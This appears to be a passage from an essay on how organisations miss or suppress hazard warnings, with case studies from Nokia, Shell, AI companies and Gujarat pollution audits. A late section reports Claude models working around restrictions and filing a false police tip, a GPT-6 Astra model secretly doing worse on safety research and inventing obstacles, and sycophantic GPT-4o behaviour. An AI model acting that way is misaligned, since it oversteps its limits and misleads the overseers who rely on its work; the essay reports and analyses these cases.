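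According to a top manager, phones came out one or two years late, but people always spoke of them as a month or two away, so nobody began improvements that would take six months. A six-month improvement looks like a serious delay when a phone is thought to be two months from completion, but it may cause no delay at all if the phone is really 18 months away.

Fear alone may not explain the failure. Vuori and Huy point out that Steve Jobs also frightened Apple's managers, but was so involved in the technology that they would have struggled to mislead him. This brief comparison with one man is not a test, but it suggests that a board worried about suppressed warnings could appoint people who understand the product, as well as trying to reduce fear among staff.

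The interviews took place from November 2012 to February 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had lost. The explanation also suits both groups, because top managers can say their staff misled them and middle managers can say they were too frightened to speak. Interviewees also remembered dates differently. One top manager dated the first news of the iPhone to autumn 2005, more than a year and a half before it went on sale, while others said it came about a year before.

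Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, and pressed them for specific occasions rather than general impressions. They also found evidence from before the outcome was clear, including two employees' personal notes from 2005 to 2007 and a 2007 news article about fear among Nokia's staff. This evidence makes it unlikely that people invented the fear afterwards, though it does not show how much the fear contributed to Nokia's decline.

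The researchers' checks with participants are less convincing. When they showed their explanation to 23 interviewees, 21 agreed, but people may find it easier to accept a researcher's explanation than to dispute it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 confirmed the main findings, and the views of the other 294 are unknown.

*Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) describes a later study by Vuori and Huy, based on 120 interviews about Nokia's change of strategy from 2007 to 2013. The board set new rules for discussion with top managers, asked for many strategic options rather than one, and encouraged them to look at data that contradicted their intuitions. These seem like good remedies for the mentality and power filters. But Nokia also replaced its chief executive and gave up its phone business in this period,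 so the study cannot isolate the effect of the new rules.

### Shell's scenarios

In 1972 Pierre Wack and his colleagues on Shell's scenario team in London presented scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. Most oil companies were planning for steady growth. In October 1973 Arab producers began an embargo, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell had at least thought about such a shock, and business schools have taught the story ever since.

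Much of this account comes from two articles Wack published in *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. He recalled that no more than about a third of Shell's important decision centers had acted on the early scenarios. Managers elsewhere found the presentations interesting but carried on as before. In Ansoff's terms, the scenarios had passed the surveillance filter but not the mentality filter. Wack concluded that scenarios had to change the assumptions managers used to interpret the news, not just describe an unwelcome future.

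The oil shock is also only one success, and people picked it as an example because it came true. Suppose a team writes three scenarios with five striking events in each, and each of the 15 events independently has a 10% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵). A fair test of Shell's scenarios would count every major event they left out as well as those they included, and the story of 1973 does not provide that count.

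Climate change is a harder test, because the harm Shell foresaw would come from its own product. Supran and colleagues note that Shell had known about the danger since at least the 1980s. In a confidential 1988 report, Shell staff warned that by the time warming became detectable, it might be too late to counter it effectively. Shell shared some of this with the public, notably in a 1991 educational film called *Climate of Concern*. But until 1998 its American arm also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed mandatory emissions cuts.

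In a 2018 article in *The Guardian*, the historian Benjamin Franta described a 1998 Shell scenario in which violent storms strike the eastern United States in 2010. Environmental groups then sue the government and fossil fuel companies for ignoring what scientists, including the companies' own, had been saying for years. Shell's planners could describe a very unwelcome future in writing, but Nokia's software managers did not feel able to do so. Shell nevertheless remained mainly an oil and gas company. Its managers may have rejected the warning, or accepted it and decided that the business was still worth the risk.

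### OpenAI's chief futurist

OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In February 2026 it disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became the company's chief futurist.

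According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (智东西, 2026), OpenAI described its chief futurist's job as studying how AI would reshape society and producing analysis to help institutions prepare. Achiam, who held the job, called it new and experimental. OpenAI said former members of the closed team were still doing similar work, according to *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026).

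In July, after about five months as chief futurist, Achiam announced that he was leaving. He said he had no particular reason and had been considering it for a long time. He thought he could also pursue the mission outside a leading laboratory now that the whole world knew about AI's potential.

吕 connects Achiam's departure to commercial pressure before OpenAI's planned stock market listing. This is an interpretation, and neither Achiam nor the company mentioned a suppressed finding or pressure on his work in their statements. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists him among several senior people who left around the same time. An unnamed source in the article described the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but gave no reason specific to him.

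OpenAI continued this kind of work after he left. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had already joined to lead a team called Strategic Futures, and 智东西 reports that the two men would overlap briefly for a handover. Outsiders would need to know which hazards each man raised and what managers did about them to judge whether the change makes the company's foresight better or worse.

### The closure of a government foresight group

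Government units face similar risks. The Strategic Futures Group belonged to the National Intelligence Council, within the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Its main product was *Global Trends*, a public report on possible developments over the next 15 to 20 years, which had appeared every four or five years since 1997. On its *Global Trends* page, ODNI describes the series as a framework for policymakers early in each administration. In the 2021 edition, the group wrote that it considered how it could be wrong and did not advocate policies.

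In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was eliminating the group. In explaining the decision, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It adds that Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and concluded that it violated professional standards for analysis in order to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

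Critics rejected this account. Former officials told *The New York Times* that the report's climate change material had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports had ever had a political agenda. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, credited earlier editions with foreseeing the possibility of global pandemics. He is right, but a series that lists many possibilities will include some that happen, as Shell's scenarios did.

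ODNI's explanation combines two complaints that deserve different responses. Poor analysis is a good reason to reject a draft and perhaps to replace the people who wrote it. But a conflict with the President's priorities is not a fault in a forecast, because a group that studies threats will sometimes find one that current policy makes worse. Closing a unit for that reason would be an unusually explicit case of the power filter. Readers cannot tell how much each complaint mattered without seeing the draft.

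Whatever the true reason for the closure, staff in similar units may now leave out findings that their own leaders would dislike.

### Whether good foresight pays

The best-known evidence that corporate foresight works concerns profit. For a 2018 paper, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum compared companies' foresight practices in 2008 with how much foresight each company needed, then looked at how the companies performed in 2015. The best-prepared companies' profitability was 33% above average, and their growth in market value was 200% above average.

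Measuring foresight in 2008 and performance in 2015 rules out the possibility that the later success caused the earlier practices. But good management may produce both good foresight and high profits. Firms that were already profitable in 2008 could also more easily afford a foresight unit, and some of them would have stayed profitable without one.

Rohrbeck and Kum did not measure missed hazards, and profit is a poor substitute. Profit would probably reflect a failure like Nokia's, in which the company itself bore the loss, but it would be much less likely to reflect one like Exxon's, because Exxon could earn money from oil for decades while other people bore most of the damage from warming. Judged by profit, a company that foresees a danger to the public and conceals it could look better prepared than one that publishes the warning and loses customers.

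Researchers could measure missed hazards by checking a company's old internal forecasts against later events, as Supran and colleagues did for warming. They would have to include hazards that the unit never mentioned, and compare its drafts with its final reports to see what managers had removed. Few companies have a reason to release these documents. Much of Exxon's record became public only after journalists began investigating the company in 2015, nearly four decades after Black's briefing.

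## Research on harms and risk assessments inside AI companies

Large AI companies employ researchers to study the harms their products may cause, and company managers decide what those researchers may publish. As with Exxon, much of what outsiders know comes from leaks, lawsuits and former staff, so the quality of the evidence varies. Internal documents are usually the best evidence, because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them, though whoever releases them chooses which ones. People can question a named witness and look into their motives, but they have to trust the journalist's judgment about an anonymous one. Still, some facts would never come out without anonymous sources.

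### Google's review of papers

In December 2020, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. The article relies mainly on internal communications and webpages that the public cannot read, and also on interviews. Google declined to comment.

*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), reprinted in full by Insurance Journal, describes a new Google review of research on "sensitive topics". These included systems that recommend web content and bias in Google's own services. The company asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, such as face analysis. The review could therefore affect which hazards researchers studied as well as how they described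 them. If a researcher chose an easier subject to avoid the review, there would be no draft of the study they had dropped.

A senior manager asked for a "positive tone" while reviewing a paper on recommendation systems shortly before publication, adding that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". Reuters saw a draft, and a later version, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), is public. The table compares the two.

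| Subject | Draft, as Reuters quoted it | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Systems can promote "disinformation" | Earlier work argued for promoting accurate information |
| Fairness | "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" | Earlier work argued for fairness |
| Range of content | "insufficient diversity of content" | Earlier work argued for diversity |
| Politics | Systems can lead to "political polarization" | Earlier work argued for reducing polarisation |
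| YouTube, which Google owns | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

Stray and colleagues turned a list of harms into a list of goals, but some of the harms remain in their paper. They warn that a system designed to maximize time spent rather than clicks could make addiction worse. Their source for the goal of accurate information is a paper called "How Facebook and Google Accidentally Created a Perfect Ecosystem for Targeted Disinformation", so a reader who checked the reference would find both the hazard and Google's name, though few readers check references. The case studies cover Facebook, Twitter and Spotify, but not YouTube.

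Reuters could not find out why the published paper left out the names of Google's researchers. According to a footnote in the 2021 version, the employer of two authors had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions.

Reuters also described changes to two other papers. In one, researchers softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at the request of company reviewers, according to an anonymous source. The other paper showed that AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. The researchers removed a passage on the legal risks after more than 100 emails with reviewers, but Google published the main finding. Readers could still learn about the privacy hazard, but they would have to work out for themselves that it might break European law.

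Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three known interventions would be about 1.5% of these, but there may have been others, and managers had most reason to intervene in papers about Google's products. The review also had a legitimate purpose. According to Google's outline of the process, reviewers assess potential harms as well as benefits and consult experts on privacy and security.

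Two of the critics gave their names. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if the company blocked papers for reasons unrelated to their quality. Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team with Mitchell, said Google had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models. Google said she had resigned, and Dean complained that the paper ignored efforts to address those harms. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

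### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 Wired reported, mostly from anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, the report had four anonymous sources, who said that at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration. An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI, also anonymous, said the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology.

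One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Although Cunningham is named, the account of his message comes from anonymous sources. Landymore paraphrases "advocacy arm" as "propaganda arm", a stronger charge. METR's staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, confirms that he had worked on the team and now works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, but does not discuss why he left.

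Wired also saw an internal message from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it brings AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should help to solve the problems it reports, or that researchers should not report a problem until they have a solution, which would delay warnings about the hazards that are hardest to fix. A spokesman denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

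Chatterji, the economists' boss, reports to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is known for managing political crises, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This gives Chatterji an interest in favourable findings, but it does not show that he interfered.

Miles Brundage is the best witness because he wrote under his own name and had managed the economists. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024) that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some constraints on publishing were reasonable in industry, and had helped to write OpenAI's, but for him they had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and said that working at the company had probably affected his analysis. His complaint was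 about policy research in general, and he did not say that anyone had blocked a finding of economic harm.

When he left, the economists moved from his team to Chatterji's, while some other projects went to Joshua Achiam, later the company's chief futurist.

OpenAI's economists have published a lot since the Wired article. *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* (June 2026) extended their main study of jobs to Europe. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (September 2026) described workers who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

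OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) may be the most useful release for finding hazards. It gives outside researchers data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can match the data to other economic statistics and look for harms that OpenAI has not reported. OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects, though it still chooses the economists.

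### The April 2026 jobs report

Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, published OpenAI's most direct work on job losses. Alex Martin Richmond, an economist at the company, sorted 921 American occupations by asking whether AI could do much of the work, whether the work still needed a person, and whether lower prices would create enough new demand to keep people employed. The results were:

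- 18% of jobs face a relatively high risk of automation in the short term.
- 24% will reorganize, and employment in them may fall.
- 12% could grow because of AI.
- 46% are likely to change less.

Richmond stressed that these are not forecasts of job losses. But employment could fall in the first two groups, which make up 42% of jobs, or about 62 million. The press mostly treated the report as reassuring. Axios, which saw it first, ran *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), and Morningstar carried a story about OpenAI countering gloomier forecasts by putting "just 18%" of jobs at higher risk. The same numbers could also have supported an alarming headline.

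The results depend heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI makes workers in an occupation 10% more productive and the price of their work falls by 10%. Employers then need about 4.5% fewer workers if customers buy 5% more (1.05 ÷ 1.10), but about 4.5% more workers if customers buy 15% more. Richmond had no direct measurements of this response for most occupations, so he used one of OpenAI's own models to estimate it, and described the estimates as rough.

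The model estimated that a 10% price cut would raise demand for teachers' work by 3% to 4.5%, while a study of Wisconsin teachers implied about 7%. A smaller rise in demand means more lost jobs, so the model's estimate was the more pessimistic one, although an AI company's model might be expected to give optimistic answers. This is the only comparison with clear numbers, which is too little to judge hundreds of estimates. OpenAI's own accounts also differ on how to classify some occupations. Axios lists software developers among the jobs that could grow, while OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganize.

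Richmond also checked whether unemployment had risen more in the occupations most at risk. From early 2024 to early 2026, it rose from 3.3% to 3.6% in the high-risk group and from 4.5% to 5.1% in the group with less immediate change. The second group's increase was twice as large in percentage points, but the gap between the groups was smaller in relative terms (13% against 9%).

This test could easily miss one of the most plausible harms, which is that AI makes it harder for new graduates to find a first job. Richmond grouped unemployed people by their most recent occupation, so graduates who have never had a job don't belong to any group. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and that AI may be part of the reason. The gap in the test may not be deliberate,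 since government statistics record occupations in this way. OpenAI acknowledges that the effects may appear first in hiring and entry-level work.

Brookings, an American think tank, gives reasons to distrust early findings in either direction. Occupations that use AI heavily differ in other ways, such as how many people employers hired during the pandemic, and new technologies have often taken years to affect economic data. OpenAI's economists may therefore have found little harm because there was little to find.

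The jobs report shows that OpenAI will publish some unwelcome numbers. It does not settle the dispute about earlier research, because Wired's sources complained about work the public has not seen, and OpenAI published the report after that criticism. Comparing drafts with the final text, as Reuters did at Google, would be more informative.

### Meta's studies of its users

Meta's studies concern feeds and virtual reality rather than chatbots, but the evidence about them includes court records and sworn testimony. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave journalists and Congress thousands of pages of internal documents. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with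 the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both the slide and Meta's reply relied on what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect, which may differ from its actual effect.

Filings by American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies describe a better study. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study people who gave up Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filings, Meta ended the project and attributed the results to negative media coverage of the company. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about it to how tobacco companies had behaved.

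Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. The objection has some merit, since people who give up Facebook know it and may expect to feel better. But researchers can't hide this from participants in any such study, and Meta could have tried a better design. Hunt Allcott and colleagues had already published a randomized experiment in 2020 in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better well-being. Because a different team ran that experiment and the break was longer, it makes Meta's finding more credible, although its participants also knew which group they were in.

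The filings quote genuine documents, but lawyers trying to win a case chose the passages. The full records might show more or less internal disagreement about the method than those passages do.

Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality and suppressed evidence of harm. Both gave their names and could face legal consequences for lying. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That number is some evidence against a general ban on such research, but it does not show which questions the company's lawyers allowed.

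The leaks may have made companies less willing to look for harm. Haugen could copy the Instagram slide only because Meta had surveyed teenagers. A rival that had done no such survey would have had no damaging findings to leak, and its managers could truthfully have said they knew of no problem.

### Nine days for safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had only nine days to test it, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. The Washington Post had earlier reported that the testing was squeezed into a week, and quoted someone who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The sources in both articles were anonymous. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

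A shorter test is less likely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 conversations, but a 63% chance in 1,000. Recognising a dangerous reply and working out how serious it is also takes time.

The Journal's sources said a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment, from August 2024, rated persuasion a borderline "medium" risk, and the company's rules permitted the release of medium-risk models. These documents therefore do not confirm that OpenAI broke its rules. They also cannot show how carefully staff worked in May, because OpenAI published the assessment three months after the launch.

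### The sycophantic update

The main evidence about GPT-4o's sycophancy is OpenAI's own account. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It praised bad plans and could reinforce people's anger or doubts. Users noticed quickly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured it. Managers weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision the company later called wrong.

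OpenAI's testers had noticed something and told the right people, so the main failure was not taking the hazard seriously enough. Users' approval was also a poor measure of safety in this case, because people enjoy flattery. A training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause, so OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to judge whether it was ready.

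Testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published how often this happens. The company promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results look good. That rule would probably have delayed the GPT-4o update by a few days while someone wrote a test for flattery.

### Researchers who assess their own work

Leaks and scandals reveal little about ordinary projects. In the summer of 2023, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies, each with at least 5,000 employees, about the possible harms of their work (*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, 2025). The interviewees were anonymous, but the interviewers chose them for their jobs rather than because they had a complaint, which makes them more representative than sources who approach a journalist.

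Four things affected whether the interviewees considered harm: their relationship with product teams, a culture that put innovation and speed first, misunderstandings about what societal impact means, and a lack of support for assessing it. Many believed their research affected society only when a product team used it, but they often did not know when or how that would happen and had little influence over it. Some therefore left it to the product team to assess harms.

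Hazards can be missed even without pressure to be positive. A researcher might develop a method for recognising emotions in voices and assume that a product team will check how customers use it, while the product team assumes that the researcher checked the method before publishing it. Neither then asks what happens when an employer uses the method to monitor a call centre. The British foresight panels left a similar gap, but between industries rather than colleagues.

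University ethics boards would not usually fill the gap either. Deng and colleagues point out that these boards assess risks to study participants and deliberately avoid judging how the findings might later affect society.

Two of the study's authors worked at Microsoft Research and the third did the work as an intern there, so the study had a corporate sponsor too. They recruited partly through contacts and company email lists, and several interviewees specialised in responsible AI, so the interviewees may have thought about harm more than most researchers do. Across all parts of the study, participants in 11 sessions declined to be recorded, possibly because they worried about their employers or about unpublished ideas. When the authors later wanted people to try a form for assessing harms on current projects, some full-time researchers refused because competitors might learn of their work,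 so the authors recruited 15 interns instead.

### Scores for safety frameworks

Companies' written commitments are easier to compare than their conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored the documents in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

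Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, which includes whether staff can raise concerns. On the study's scale, 0% means that a document does not mention a subject and 10% means that it barely does. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk not already listed. Most monitored two to four familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A team that follows such a document closely could test every category very well and still miss a hazard outside them.

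The scores measure what companies' documents say, and their conduct may be better or worse. A company may have a good confidential channel for worried staff and never mention it in its framework. Another may promise openness and not deliver it. The researchers cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised. They also scored whether a company described a process, not how good the process was, so a company could get full marks for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything.

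SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest, because the criteria come from its own earlier proposal for managing AI risk and it had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the researchers disclosed this and published the reasons for all 780 scores, so G42's competitors can check them. Companies have also revised their documents since, including Anthropic, which in February 2026 replaced the version that the study scored.

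### Companies that report their own failures

Some AI companies have published hazards that outsiders would probably not have found. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

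The false tip was marked as spam, so the police might never have traced it to an AI company. Reporting it brought Anthropic bad publicity and a rebuke from the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company's decision to report it is good evidence that it does not suppress every embarrassing hazard. The delay shows that its monitoring missed the incident for some time.

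OpenAI published an equally awkward finding on 4 November 2026, that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the first description and about 16% under the second. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

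The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Concealed poor work is more harmful than open refusal because a team using the model to look for hazards may take a weak result as a sign that there are none. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause.

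Both companies wrote their disclosures for the public. The disclosures are strong evidence of the failures they describe, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing ones, but they are weaker evidence of how common such failures are, because the company decides which incidents to investigate and how to describe them.

A company can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose that automatic monitoring finds 30 incidents in a set of records, and staff who read a random sample of the same records, without seeing the monitor's alerts, find 20. If ten incidents are on both lists, the monitor caught half of those the staff found, so it probably catches about half of all incidents. The total would then be about 60, of which the two searches together found 40. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is too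 low if both searches find the same obvious incidents and miss the same subtle ones, which seems likely for AI systems that conceal what they do. Companies could still publish the overlap between their searches, which would be more informative than a list of incidents alone.

Comparing companies by how many failures they disclose would be a mistake, because a high count may only mean that people are more willing to report failures, as in the hospitals Edmondson studied.

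### Whether companies gain from stressing danger

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate danger for their own benefit. eWeek reports that David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shaping the rules to suit itself. For example, a compulsory safety test that costs $5 million would hardly affect a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could ruin a start-up. A warning can also work as advertising, because a product that might transform the economy sounds like a good investment.

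The accusation is about a possible motive and is not evidence that any warning is false. Sacks also had a motive to dismiss warnings, because he represented an administration that opposed strict regulation.

An economic forecast that warns of harm from AI can also serve as advertising for it. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. In the most extreme, nearly one in five people who do cognitive work is unemployed, but AI also does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. Investors might see an opportunity in that last scenario even though workers might feel threatened by it.

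Yet Anthropic has also published findings that make its technology look less powerful. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. Both may be right, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the future. Still, a company that cared only about spreading alarm would have had little reason to let McCrory say this. McCrory also helped write the scenarios, which present a frightening possibility.

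AI companies have the strongest motive to exaggerate dangers that imply a powerful product and that the whole industry shares. They have much less reason to exaggerate a false tip to the police or a chatbot that flatters its users, because these make one company look careless. A developer could therefore warn loudly about superintelligence and still keep quiet about what its current model does to lonely teenagers. Parents would not learn much about those effects from its public warnings about superintelligence.

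## What happens when the payer, the reviewer or the question is changed

Companies choose and pay most of the auditors who check them. A randomized trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat provides the best causal evidence on whether this changes what auditors report.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

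Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly put 233 into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
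- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

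Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

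The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. When the same audit firm worked under both systems at once, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, puts the drop at 28%. The estimated drop is less certain than the estimate for false reports, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

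The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits made plants cut pollution where they expected the regulator to act on the results. It often threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely when they exceeded it slightly.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the bonuses began, but the researchers did not randomize that change. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, since without re-checks an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. Assigning auditors at random without fixing their fees could also have failed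 if plants had bargained the fees below the cost of the work.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. According to J-PAL, the regulator has used software since 2015 to assign auditors at random across the state. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and they no longer choose the auditor.

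### How much a clean report should reassure a reader

The trial's figures show how much to trust a clean report, meaning one that puts a plant within the limit. Bayes' rule gives the chance that such a plant is really over it:

P(over | clean) = P(clean | over) × P(over) ÷ P(clean)

Under the old system, 59 of every 100 plants were over the limit for particulates, and auditors reported seven as over. Assuming, in the auditors' favour, that all seven were among the 59, the other 52 received clean reports, so P(clean | over) was 52/59, or 88%. Of the 93 plants with clean reports, 52, or 56%, were therefore over the limit. A reader who knew only the overall rate would have put the chance at 59%, so a clean report lowered it by only three percentage points.

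Auditors were somewhat more informative about other pollutants. The table uses approximate figures for all pollutants combined. For both systems, it sets the starting chance of a violation at the rate that re-checks found under the old system.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that auditors report as clean | 65% | 14% |
| Chance of a violation before the report | 44% | 44% |
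| Chance of a violation after a clean report | 34% | 10% |

These figures again assume that auditors never report a false violation. Real auditors make mistakes in both directions, and pollution can change between visits, so the true chances of a violation after a clean report are probably higher in both columns. When the plant pays, a report of a violation deserves more trust than a clean one, because the auditor usually has little to gain by inventing a violation.

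Anyone reading a company's assessment of its own product could do the same calculation if they knew how often such assessments miss a real hazard. Finding that rate requires re-checking a random sample, as a dispute about carbon offsets shows. Offset projects sell credits for reducing emissions, and their developers choose and pay the auditors. Researchers examined 95 projects whose credits had passed an audit but were overstated. One of the researchers, Cynthia Giles, told the news outlet Drilled that science did not support the claim that auditors provide independent assurance. Verra, the registry that had certified the projects, replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked projects they knew to be overstated, out of 2,485. The 95 projects, about 4% of the total, show that auditors missed serious problems, but the rest could be much better or just as bad.

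### Changing who appoints the auditor

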